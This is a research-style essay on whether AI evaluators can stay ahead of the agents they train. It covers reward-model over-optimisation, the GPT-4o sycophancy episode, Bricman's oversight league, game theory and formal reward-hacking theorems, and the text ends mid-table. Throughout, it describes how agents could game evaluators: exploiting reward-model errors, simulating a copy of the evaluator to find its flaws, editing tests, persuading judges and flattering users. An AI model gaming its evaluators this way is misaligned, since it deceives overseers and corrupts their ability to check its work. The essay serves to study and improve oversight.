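# Can an evaluator keep a provable advantage over the AI it trains?

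## Training games and the proposal to keep the evaluator ahead

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system, called the agent, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm then makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. The agent's policy gives the probability of each possible action in every situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as a simple example. At each step, the thermostat turns the heater on or off, and it receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random, and the temperature swings. After many rounds, it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm, because those actions earned more reward.

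A thermometer can be used to check how well a thermostat works, but no instrument can measure the quality of an essay or a piece of medical advice. For tasks like these, developers use an evaluator, meaning whatever scores the agent's work. It can be a person, a neural network that imitates people's ratings, or another AI system instructed to act as a judge. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra described training one powerful network with human feedback on a wide variety of difficult tasks as the most straightforward route to AI that transforms science and technology. During such training, the agent may become better at its work than the evaluator is at judging it. The question is whether the evaluator can be kept ahead by design, and whether anyone could prove that it will stay ahead.

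### How an evaluator trains an agent

The standard evaluator for a language model is a reward model, and building one starts with people. They read a prompt *x* and two answers to it, and mark the better one. A network then learns to give each answer *y* a score *r(x, y)*, such that the gap between two scores predicts the human choice:

probability that people prefer *y*₁ to *y*₂ = σ( *r(x, y*₁*)* − *r(x, y*₂*)* )

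Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wide gap gives a probability near 0 or 1. For InstructGPT, whose training method OpenAI later used for ChatGPT, this stage used about 33,000 prompts.

After that, training can continue without people. The agent writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm compares each score with a baseline, often the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The first scores about 0.53 above the average of the other three, so the algorithm adjusts the agent to make that answer more likely. The last scores 0.4 below its baseline, so it becomes less likely. This loop may repeat for thousands of batches of prompts, and in the classic method the reward model stays fixed throughout.

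Most recipes add a brake. The quantity that the algorithm maximises is

average of *r(x, y)* − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the policy before this stage of training, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the first has drifted from the second. A large β keeps the agent close to where it began. A small β leaves it freer to chase the score.

An AI judge can take over the scoring or supply the comparisons from which a reward model learns. In the basic version, a developer gives a language model the question, two answers and instructions for judging them, and the model gives a verdict. Anthropic's Constitutional AI adds a written list of principles, and the judge picks the answer that better fits a principle from the list. In a newer variant, the judge works through a rubric written for the particular prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest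 five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. Its hard rules include requirements for exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and its softer principles cover clarity and style. Rubrics make judging more like checking requirements than stating a preference, but a person or, more usually, another model still has to write them.

### Why the score can rise while the work gets worse

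The reward model's score is a proxy for the quality that developers want. It can be written as *r = q + e*, where *q* is the real quality of an answer and *e* is the reward model's error. Training searches for answers with high *r*. Early on, the easy gains are in *q*, as the agent stops rambling and starts answering the question. As those gains run out, a growing share of the remaining gains is in *e*, and training raises *e* as readily as *q* because the score doesn't distinguish between them. The score keeps rising, while quality peaks and then declines.

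Lambert's chapter on over-optimization distinguishes it from overfitting, the more familiar problem in machine learning. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised agent does get higher scores from the reward model, on new prompts as well as old, but the reward model was a flawed measure from the start. Typical results are long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and repeated rare words that happen to score well because of a quirk in the reward model.

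OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The update finished rolling out to the public on April 25, 2025. Among other changes, it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. The standing tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, then began a full rollback on April 28.

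Several changes were made at once, so it is unclear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback contributed. In *Lecture 9* of a course on the subject, Lambert gives the intuition that reinforcement learning will always move whichever objective is easiest to move. Pleasing people is presumably easier than being right. OpenAI's account requires only that agreeable answers earned more thumbs-up clicks and that training reinforced whatever earned them. On that account, the model did not need to be cunning or to know anything about its evaluators. Lambert regards over-optimization as unavoidable wherever the reward comes from a learned model, but says that larger models, groups of reward models and a KL penalty can reduce it.

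### Players, payoffs and best responses

A training game is a training process in which the agent's reward depends on an evaluator or opponent that it can try to beat. Gaming the evaluator means getting a high score for work that falls short of the standard the score is meant to measure. In game theory terms, each player has a set of strategies, and the payoff *u(a, e)* is what the agent receives when it plays strategy *a* against the evaluator's strategy *e*. The game is zero-sum if the evaluator's payoff is always −*u(a, e)*, so that whatever one player gains the other loses. A strategy *a\** is a best response to *e* if no other strategy gives the agent a higher payoff against *e*, meaning *u(a\*, e)* ≥ *u(a, e)* for every *a* the agent could play.

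Suppose an evaluator has time to check either the citations in a report or the arithmetic, but not both, and an agent can fake either. The agent earns 1 if the fake gets through and 0 if the evaluator catches it. If the evaluator always checks citations, the agent's best response is to fake the arithmetic. If the evaluator then switches to checking arithmetic, the agent's best response is to fake the citations. If each player keeps responding to the other's last move, they will repeat this cycle indefinitely, and neither will get better at the game.

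In these terms, ordinary training against a reward model searches for a best response to a fixed opponent. Any flaw in the evaluator therefore remains exploitable throughout the search. The KL penalty stops the search early but doesn't fix the flaw.

### The oversight league

The obvious remedy is to train the evaluator too. In 2022, Paul Bricman proposed a scheme for this called oversight league in *Hypothesis Subspace*, a collection of alignment proposals written at Refine, a programme hosted by the company Conjecture. The agent and evaluator train against each other, so that each improves by finding the other's weak spots, and the evaluator gets additional training signals meant to keep it ahead. Bricman wanted the lead to be consistent and hoped it might be provable.

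The argument for the scheme has five assumptions.

1. Nobody will write down human values exactly before AI transforms the world. The best available substitute is an approximate model of them, and so an imperfect evaluator.
2. An agent above a certain level of capability can game any fixed evaluator, and an agent that keeps improving faster than its evaluator will eventually game that one too. An evaluator's capability here means its ability to avoid being gamed.
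3. People cannot fill the role for long, because human ability to evaluate does not grow at an arbitrary rate.
4. The agent can learn from an evaluator that is slightly ahead of it, but only within a fairly narrow band of lead.
5. Even a small lead for the agent is catastrophic, since it could use the opening to secure a lasting advantage while escaping the evaluator's notice.

Symbols, which Bricman does not use, show where the inference relies on each assumption. Let *A(t)* be the agent's capability at time *t* and *E(t)* the evaluator's. Under the second assumption, the agent can game the evaluator once *A(t)* exceeds *E(t)*. Under the fifth, a single such moment loses everything, so *E(t)* ≥ *A(t)* must hold throughout training. A fixed evaluator has a constant *E*, which an agent that keeps improving will eventually exceed. The evaluator must therefore improve too, and under the third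 assumption it cannot be a person. The first assumption explains why anyone relies on an evaluator with exploitable flaws at all.

Bricman concludes that the evaluator must improve at least as fast as the agent. The second and fifth assumptions alone don't imply this, because an evaluator with a large head start could improve more slowly and still be ahead when training ends. Under the fourth assumption, the lead can never exceed some width *w*, because a wider lead would leave the agent nothing to learn from. The evaluator can then improve more slowly for a while, but over any stretch of training its total improvement can fall short of the agent's by at most *w*.

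The support for that fourth assumption is thin, and part of it counts against the assumption. Bricman appeals to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces fake images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. GANs work despite the imbalance between the two networks at any given time, but they are notoriously hard to train. Bricman also appeals to ordinary supervised learning, where a network that begins knowing nothing learns from a fixed set of correct answers, despite the huge gap between the two. If anything, this suggests that the band is wide when the feedback is graded finely enough, which would help the league because the evaluator could keep a comfortable lead instead of a precarious one.

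### The training signals

The league takes its name and part of its design from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar learned by playing against a population of opponents, some of which were included only to expose its weaknesses. Bricman lists five signals.

| Signal | Who receives it | What the player trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Present exploitation | Agent and evaluator | The opponent's newest version |
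| Past exploitation | Agent and evaluator | A mixture of the opponent's earlier versions |
| Future exploitation | Evaluator only | Simulated later versions of the agent |
| Adversarial robustness | Mainly the evaluator | Inputs altered slightly, within a set bound, to cause the largest error |
| Contrastive dreaming | Mainly the evaluator | Inputs altered heavily to earn the highest score, then labelled as bad |

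The evaluator and the agent learn mostly from present exploitation, in which each trains against the other's current version, but this also makes them cycle between citations and arithmetic. Past exploitation addresses the cycling by training each player against earlier versions of the other. An evaluator that still faces last month's agents has to keep catching their tricks, so it can't neglect citations when it switches to checking arithmetic. An agent that still faces earlier evaluators learns to find blind spots that persist across many versions.

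These two signals treat the players alike, so they give no reason to expect that the evaluator will be ahead. The other three are meant to give it the advantage. In one of them, future exploitation, the trainer simulates several updates to both players to see how the agent would respond to a change in the evaluator. The trainer then adjusts only the present evaluator, steering it away from changes that the agent could easily counter. Researchers had already tried this technique, called unrolling, on GANs. Its drawback is that it requires simulating an agent more advanced than the current one. Bricman would run the simulation in an isolated environment, but concedes that a sufficiently aware agent could still behave in ways that bend the resulting update in its favour. Bricman thought this unlikely to succeed without setting off alarms in the evaluator.

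Adversarial robustness techniques are standard in image recognition, where changes too faint for a person to see can make a network misclassify a picture. Training on these altered pictures makes the network more resistant to such changes, and some versions of the method provide a mathematical bound on the worst case.

Contrastive dreaming appears to be Bricman's own invention. It builds on DeepDream, a Google technique that alters an image step by step to raise a network's confidence that it contains, say, a dog. The resulting image is full of dog-like features but doesn't look like a real dog. Bricman proposes using the same method to find the input that the evaluator rates most highly, then giving that input back to the evaluator as an example of something bad. In effect, the trainer exploits a flaw in the evaluator before the agent can, then fixes it. The trainer needs no human labels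 for this, only access to the evaluator's internals, which gives it an advantage over the agent as long as the agent lacks that access.

The labelling method assumes that whatever the evaluator scores highest is bad. This is probably true while the evaluator is crude, but as it improves, more of its top-scoring examples will deserve their scores, and the labels will begin to teach it that excellent work is bad. The scheme needs an independent check on the dreamed examples and does not contain one. The evaluator learns what people want from a fixed set of good examples that people supply at the start and a growing set of bad ones from the agent. Many different standards could fit the same starting examples, and Bricman granted that pressure from the agent might not move the evaluator all the way to the right one.

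### What the proposal leaves unproved

The proposal contains no theorem and no experiment. Bricman hoped to get proofs from game theory, applied to future exploitation, and from the worst-case bounds that come with some kinds of robustness training. The game theory would need a properly specified game, but the proposal specifies that game only loosely. In reply to the worry that the evaluator and the agent might collude, Bricman says that the league is zero-sum, so they cannot both win. But Bricman also says that the evaluator's objective does not depend entirely on the agent, because the evaluator has to estimate accurately what people would approve of. If the agent does good work and the evaluator accurately gives it a high score, both win. The league may be close to zero-sum when the agent is trying to pass off bad work, but a guarantee that holds for zero-sum games does not automatically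 carry over to other cases.

The second assumption places every agent and every evaluator on a single line of capability, but a reader of the proposal gave a counterexample. Let *S* be a very strong evaluator and *A* an agent able to game it. Let *W* be an evaluator that is very weak except that it rejects any agent whose source code matches *A*'s. Almost any other agent, say *B*, can game *W* but not *S*. On a single line, *A* would have to be above *S*, *S* at or above *B*, *B* above *W*, and *W* at or above *A*. That would put *A* above itself, so no such line exists. Bricman agreed that this was the most fragile of the five assumptions, but doubted that league training would ever produce an evaluator like *W*. He may well be right, but milder versions of the problem are easy to imagine, such as an evaluator that is better than the agent at mathematics and worse at persuasion. The evaluator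 would then have to be ahead on every kind of task that the agent might choose, which is much more to prove.

Bricman considers the evaluator's advantage lost if the agent internally simulates the evaluator and games it. This follows from the proposal's definition of an evaluator's capability as its ability to avoid being gamed. But the definition conflates simulating an evaluator with gaming it, and an agent could do the first without the second. It might hold a perfect copy of its evaluator, test every answer on the copy in advance, and still never get bad work accepted, because no bad work would pass. For example, anyone can read the code of a sound proof checker and predict its every verdict, but the checker will still reject any supposed proof of a false statement. A reward model lacks this guarantee, so an agent with a copy of one can search it for errors that training would otherwise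 have taken much longer to find.

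## What counts as an advantage, and what a proof of one says

An evaluator can have an advantage over an agent without being more capable. For example, a sound proof checker can be far less capable than the mathematicians whose proofs it checks. An advantage can be greater ability, an easier task or a better position in the game, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

Bricman's argument is about ability. A grandmaster marking a beginner's chess games spots the errors because she would not have made them. Tests can measure an advantage in ability, but it lasts only until the beginner catches up.

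An evaluator may instead have the easier task. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them and confirm the answer in a minute. The multiplication gets no harder as the agent gets better at factoring. Some claims take much more work to check, though, such as the claim that a huge number has no factors in a certain range.

The rules may also favour one side. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) describes a game in which a submarine occupies two adjacent squares of a three-by-three grid and a bomber that cannot see it drops one bomb. Eight of the twelve possible placements include a corner. If the submarine picks one of those eight at random, each square has at most a one-in-four chance of containing part of it, so even a brilliant bomber can do no better than that. Game theory can prove this kind of advantage by working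 out the value of the game.

### The value of a game

Take the evaluator that has time to check either a report's citations or its arithmetic, and suppose that faked arithmetic is now worth twice as much to the agent as faked citations. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Evaluator checks arithmetic | Evaluator checks citations |
|---|---|---|
| Agent fakes citations | 1 | 0 |
| Agent fakes arithmetic | 0 | 2 |

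Suppose the evaluator checks the arithmetic with probability *p*. Faking citations then earns the agent *p* on average, and faking arithmetic earns it 2(1 − *p*). The two are equal at *p* = 2/3, where each earns 2/3. At any other *p*, one of the fakes earns more than that, so 2/3 is the lowest average to which the evaluator can hold the agent. The agent can guarantee itself the same amount by faking citations two times in three. The value of this game is therefore 2/3. (Karlin and Peres work through the same payoffs as a game of guessing which hand holds a coin.)

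John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value *V*:

max over *a* of min over *e* of *u(a, e)* = *V* = min over *e* of max over *a* of *u(a, e)*

Here *a* and *e* may be mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each action, and *u* is the agent's average payoff. The left side is the highest average payoff the agent can guarantee itself, and the right side is the lowest the evaluator can limit it to. The two sides are always equal under this minimax theorem.

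The guarantee holds against every opponent because ability affects only an opponent's choice of strategy. Once the evaluator commits to its two-thirds mix, every row of the table, and any mixture of rows, gives the agent an average of 2/3. The evaluator can even announce its probabilities in advance without losing the guarantee. According to lecture notes for the University of Pennsylvania's *NETS 412*, a course on algorithmic game theory, a player in such games gains nothing from knowing the strategy a smart opponent has committed to.

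But a guaranteed value may be a poor one. When both players use their best mix in the checking game, five fakes in nine still get through. The evaluator already chooses what to check as well as anyone can, so making it cleverer at choosing would not help. Its designer can improve its position by changing the game. For example, giving the evaluator time to check both parts would reduce the value to zero.

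### Nim with heaps of 3, 4 and 5

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps. On each turn, a player picks one heap and takes at least one counter from it, up to the whole heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins. Bouton (1901), in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*, gave a rule for winning and proved that it works.

The rule uses binary notation, which writes each number as a sum of ones, twos, fours and so on. The exclusive-or of the heap sizes has a 1 in each column that contains an odd number of 1s, and a 0 in every other column.

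| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 010 in binary, or 2. Bouton called a position safe if its exclusive-or is 0, and the winning strategy is to leave a safe position after every turn. To find the move, the player takes the exclusive-or of each heap with 2, which would change the heaps of 3, 4 and 5 to 1, 6 and 7. Players can only remove counters, so the only winning move is to take two from the heap of 3, which leaves 1, 4 and 5.

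From there the first player can always win. Any move changes a single heap, so it changes at least one binary digit and leaves that column with an odd number of 1s. Any move from a safe position therefore leads to an unsafe one. The first player can then make the position safe again. She finds the leftmost column with an odd number of 1s, picks a heap with a 1 in that column, changes that 1 to a 0 and sets the digits to its right so that every column is even. The move is legal because changing that 1 to a 0 makes the heap smaller, whatever happens to the digits to its right. For instance, if the opponent cuts the 5 to 2, the heaps are 1, 4 and 2, and she replies by cutting the 4 to 3. The heaps keep shrinking until no counters remain. An empty table is a safe position, and only the first player's moves lead to safe positions, so she takes the last counter.

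A program that follows this rule takes a few lines of code. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the starting position is worth 1 to the player who moves first, and she can secure that value without randomness. She would beat even a superintelligence that had a copy of the program.

The same program would lose if it had to move first from 1, 4 and 5 against anyone who knew the rule. Bouton listed 35 safe positions with three heaps of fewer than 16 counters each. There are 455 ways to choose three different heap sizes from 1 to 15, so if one is chosen at random, the first player can force a win 12 times in 13. The setup determines which player can force a win, regardless of how skilled either player is.

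### What oversight would need in order to work like this

For an evaluator to be in the first player's position, the training game must favour it under perfect play, and it must be able to compute its winning moves quickly. Nim is an impartial game, meaning that both players have the same moves available from any position. In every position of such a game, one player can force a win. But some impartial games, such as Node Kayles and Geography, are PSPACE-complete, which makes them as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody knows a rule for finding the winning moves in these games that stays fast as the board grows. An evaluator could therefore be in a winning position and still lose because it could not work out which moves to make.

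The agent must also be unable to move outside the rules. Bouton's proof covers an opponent who removes counters from heaps, but not one who can rewrite the program or bribe the referee. An AI agent may be able to persuade the evaluator, edit the tests or find a bug in the scoring software, and a proof that leaves out these moves does not show that the evaluator keeps its advantage against them.

Finally, the definition of winning has to match what people want. Bouton also analysed a version of Nim in which whoever takes the last counter loses. The safe positions are the same until near the end, when two heaps of one counter each stop being safe. A program written for the ordinary game would play this version well almost to the end, then leave two single counters and lose. An evaluator whose scoring rule is slightly wrong could fail in the same way.

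Formal proof checking comes close to meeting all these conditions, although someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what people meant. For essays or medical advice, no one has a rule that serves the same purpose as the exclusive-or.

### Why abilities do not lie on one line

Bricman's second assumption ranks agents and evaluators on a single scale, with the higher-ranked player beating the lower. Nim fits this assumption poorly, even leaving aside the effect of position. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, built an AlphaZero-style system for Nim and trained it on boards with five, six and seven heaps. The system used one neural network to suggest moves and judge positions, and it searched through possible continuations. Bouton's rule gives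 the right answer for every position, so they could check the network's judgments exactly.

On five heaps, the network correctly judged who was winning 90% of the time after 500 rounds of training. Its accuracy was a little above 60% on six heaps and around 50%, no better than chance, on seven. More searching did not always help. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9. The network assigned a probability of 97.4% to taking eight, and the search had still not found the right move after more than 4 million simulated continuations.

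The exclusive-or is hard for a network to learn because it depends on every heap. If one heap is hidden, the others give no information about who is winning, whereas most of a chess position usually gives a good idea of the whole. To check that the network was the problem, Zhou and Riis replaced it with lookup tables on the five-heap board and kept the rest of the training the same. The tables gave the best move about twice as often, but their estimates of who was ahead were barely more accurate.

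A method that produces superhuman chess players did badly at Nim, a game that a schoolchild can master with pencil and paper, so strength at one task is weak evidence of strength at another. Weaker opponents have also found ways to beat superhuman Go programs. The Nim result covers only one way of training, and an agent that can write code could use Bouton's rule, though it would still lose from heaps of 1, 4 and 5.

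The checking game also contradicts a single scale, and its players are ordinary, whereas the source-code evaluator in the earlier counterexample looks contrived. An evaluator that checks citations catches an agent that fakes citations but loses to one that fakes arithmetic. An evaluator that checks arithmetic does the reverse. These results form a cycle, so no ranking puts every winner above the player it beats. Training would produce these same players if each side kept responding to the other's last move.

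Bricman thinks how much this matters depends partly on whether intelligence turns out to be very general or more specialised. If it is very general, a player that is better at one thing will tend to be better at everything, and measuring ability on a single scale will do little harm. If it is more specialised, the evaluator's average lead can be misleading. Suppose an evaluator scores 9 out of 10 at spotting errors in mathematics, 9 in code and 3 in rhetoric, and an agent scores 5, 5 and 4 at hiding them. The evaluator is well ahead on average, but the agent can hide its errors in rhetoric, where it scores higher.

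Ratings soften the single scale without giving it up. The Elo system, which chess federations use, turns the gap between two ratings into odds:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

A player with a 400-point Elo lead should win about 91% of games. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models oversight as a game between players of unequal capability and gives them Elo scores specific to oversight. This separates skill at overseeing from general skill, but a rating still summarises results against a particular pool of opponents. In the Nim experiments, the seven-heap system's rating against its own earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds while its judgment of positions stayed close to chance.

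### Completeness and soundness

Computer scientists require two properties of a verifier, the party in a proof system that decides whether to accept a claim. Completeness means that an honest player with a correct answer can get it accepted. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a wrong answer with a stated probability, however the other side defends it. Neither property is enough alone, because an evaluator could be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything.

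Suppose a report has 100 citations, and call it good if they are all real and bad if at least 25 are invented. The evaluator picks one at random and looks it up. A good report always passes, so completeness is perfect. A bad report fails with probability at least 1/4, however persuasive it is, because the evaluator checks only the source. If the evaluator repeats the check 16 times, with a new random pick each time, it will catch a bad report about 99% of the time. But if one invented citation is enough to make a report bad, a single look-up may have only a 1% chance of finding it, and the evaluator would have to look up nearly all 100 to catch it reliably.

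All of this assumes that the evaluator can tell a real citation from an invented one when it checks. Theorems about debate, in which a second AI attacks the first one's answer, make a similar assumption. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) represents human judgment as an oracle whose answers to the simplest questions are correct by definition. The paper proves soundness only relative to that oracle, so if people are wrong about the simple questions, the protocol can work as designed and still give a wrong answer to the complicated one.

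When the two guarantees conflict, designers have to choose which to keep. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps soundness. Its protocol rejects some correct arguments because their conclusions depend too delicately on individual steps, and a judge could not tell them from false arguments with the same structure. This seems the right way to err for an evaluator used in training, but an agent whose correct work keeps getting rejected will learn to produce something else.

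### How strong an equilibrium guarantee is

Soundness and completeness concern what an honest player can achieve. Whether honesty is also the player's best policy depends on the kind of equilibrium, listed here from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

| Guarantee | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Dominant strategy | The strategy is best for the player whatever the other player does |
| Nash equilibrium | Each player's strategy is a best response to the other's |
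| Stackelberg equilibrium | A leader commits first, choosing the strategy that pays best once the follower has seen it and responded as well as it can |

If both players have dominant strategies, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but the strategies in a Nash equilibrium need not be dominant. For example, the two-thirds mixes in the checking game are a Nash equilibrium, yet an evaluator that knew the agent would fake citations today would do better to check citations.

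Karlin and Peres prove that in a finite zero-sum game, the strategies in a Nash equilibrium are exactly the ones that guarantee the game's value, so each player keeps that guarantee even if the other abandons the equilibrium. That protection disappears when the players' interests partly coincide. Suppose two friends want to spend the evening together, but one prefers opera and the other football. Both going to the opera is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both going to the match. If each aims for a different equilibrium, they spend the evening apart. An oversight league in which good work benefits both agent and evaluator is partly a game of this sort.

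A Stackelberg guarantee can be weaker still, because the follower's winning strategy may depend on what the leader does. In the checking game, every fake has a check that catches it, but no single check catches them all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove soundness in this form. For each strategy of the AI defending an answer, they show how to build an opponent that keeps the defender's reward for wrong answers low, but the construction only works once the defender's strategy is fixed. In Li and colleagues' newer protocol, honest play is a dominant strategy for both sides. They expect this to make training more stable, which is plausible because each player's best strategy stays the same when the other's strategy changes.

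### Four claims that "provable" can cover

A theorem about equilibrium shows that the rules favour honesty. For instance, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the answering AI answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium of their game, where ε is a small number fixed in advance. This describes how the players would behave if each responded as well as it could.

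Brown-Cohen and colleagues separately assume that training will bring the AIs to such an equilibrium when they recommend standard methods that converge to one. Even in Nim, where the best strategy fits in a few lines of code and the reward for winning is exactly right, self-play on seven heaps came nowhere near that strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest detecting failure by checking whether the answering AI's average reward has fallen below a known threshold. But this check works only if training has produced a competent opponent, since a weak one would let a dishonest AI earn a high reward too.

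Other proofs concern the evaluator alone rather than the game. For example, a certificate might establish that replacing up to three words in an essay changes the evaluator's score by at most 0.1. This gives no protection against an agent that rewrites the whole essay, and the original score may have been wrong.

The claim that matters most to users is that the result will hold after deployment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound is an average over the questions used in training. With ε = 0.01, it allows the AI to be wrong on up to 5% of them, and those errors could all fall in one subject. If a subject makes up 2% of the training questions and the AI gets every one of them wrong, the bound still holds. If half of users' questions are then about that subject, the AI could be wrong half the time. Li and colleagues prove soundness for each question separately, so a change in the mix of questions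 does not weaken it. But someone still has to run the debate on each new question, and the guarantee does not cover an AI that answers users with no opponent to check it.

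## How agents game an evaluator, with and without a model of it

An agent can find errors in an evaluator it knows nothing about, because training reinforces whatever happens to score well. Bad behavior learned this way tends to appear throughout the agent's work, so a person who reads a few samples may spot it. A more capable agent can work out what its evaluator rewards and do good work wherever it expects a check, so the samples may not reveal bad work elsewhere.

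### When a score can be gamed

Training compares whole policies rather than single answers, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of gaming at that level. (They call it reward hacking.) Let *J*_true(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average by the true standard, and *J*_proxy(π) the total it earns from the evaluator. The two are hackable if the agent could follow some pair of policies π and π′ for which

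*J*_proxy(π′) > *J*_proxy(π) but *J*_true(π′) < *J*_true(π)

An evaluator is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that switching from π to π′ would raise the score but make the work worse by the true standard. If no such pair exists, the evaluator is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. An evaluator that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone outscores cleaning the other two rooms. Adding a point for the bedroom makes it unhackable. Any two rooms then include at least one that earns a point, so cleaning fewer rooms never scores higher than cleaning more.

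The evaluator that rewards two rooms is safe only if the robot can't choose at random whether to clean a room. Suppose it can. One policy always cleans the kitchen, which the evaluator doesn't reward, and cleans the attic nine times in ten. It earns 0.9 from the evaluator and is worth 1.9 to the owner. Another policy always cleans only the attic, so it earns 1 and is worth 1. The evaluator therefore ranks the second policy higher, even though it is worth less to the owner.

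Skalse and colleagues prove that hackability is the normal case. Their setting has finitely many situations and actions, at least two actions, no unreachable situations, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. The set of available policies must contain an open set, meaning that for some policy, every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities gives another available policy. Under these conditions, if two reward functions are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same value, they rank all the policies identically. An evaluator that gives different policies different values is therefore hackable unless it ranks them all correctly.

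The proof relies on visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each situation on average, with later steps discounted. A policy's total reward is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of visit counts, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. Suppose the evaluator's direction is north and the true one is north-east. A step west-northwest goes slightly north but away from the north-east, so it raises the score and lowers the true reward. In an open set of policies, a small enough step in any direction stays inside the set, so such a step is always available unless the two directions coincide. Discarding low-scoring policies doesn't prevent this, because the policies within a fixed margin of the best score also contain an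 open set.

The result is more encouraging if the agent can choose from only finitely many policies. As long as the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line, there is an unhackable evaluator that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking, though it can differ from that ranking only over ties. Skalse and colleagues used the condition on visit counts without stating it, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplied it.

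A language model fits neither theorem exactly. Training adjusts its word probabilities smoothly, so it has too many policies for the finite case. But it has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are possible texts, so its policies don't fill an open set either. The compass argument still suggests that its evaluator is hackable, because otherwise the score and the true reward would have to point the same way in billions of dimensions at once.

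An evaluator that scores actions by predicting their consequences can also be wrong about the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that on large sets of policies, these errors also almost always make some worse policy look better. With these errors, there is no general guarantee that a safe imperfect model exists, even for a finite set of policies.

A hackable evaluator may never be hacked in practice. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition of hackability arguably too strict, because it counts disagreements over policies that training would never reach. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead, and a dishwashing score would rank that too low, but this is not a practical concern. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, offers a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to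 Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses. It applies to evaluators whose scores correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such an evaluator is hackable if the policy with the highest score earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference is the agent before training, then training it to the highest possible score would leave it worse than not training it.

Bricman assumed that an agent above some level of capability can game any fixed evaluator. The theorem supports part of this, since it implies that nearly any imperfect evaluator has exploitable errors. It gives no estimate of how capable an agent must be to find them or how much harm they would do. It also applies to each new version of an improving evaluator. An oversight league therefore can't keep its evaluator ahead by removing every error. It has to find the errors the agent would reach first,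 or limit how far the agent can search.

### Gaming by search alone

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao and colleagues, measured how far a search for high scores can go before answer quality falls. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on its labels. They then selected answers with high proxy scores and used the gold-standard model to check whether the answers were improving.

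One of their two methods shows how little an agent needs to know. In best-of-*n* sampling, the agent writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Nobody trains the agent, so it receives no information about the proxy at all. The gold-standard score of the chosen answer still rises and then falls as the selection gets more intense. Gao and colleagues fitted it with the curve

gold-standard score = *d*(α − β*d*)

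where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the chosen answers and the agent's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on such things as the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the score peaks at 1 when *d* is 2, and the whole gain has gone by the time *d* reaches 4. Reinforcement learning, their other method, also produced a rise and a fall. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), later work found the same shape in methods that train on people's preferences directly, with no reward model.

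Gao and colleagues' proxies gave only a score, but developers now also use reasoning judges, which write out their thinking before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether this makes a judge harder to game. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these scores to train judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges learned to predict the score directly. Others first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, then practised matching its scores. The researchers then used these judges to train agents of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold-standard judge score the agents on 1,000 new prompts.

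| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold-standard judge (100 = perfect) | Agents' gold-standard scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
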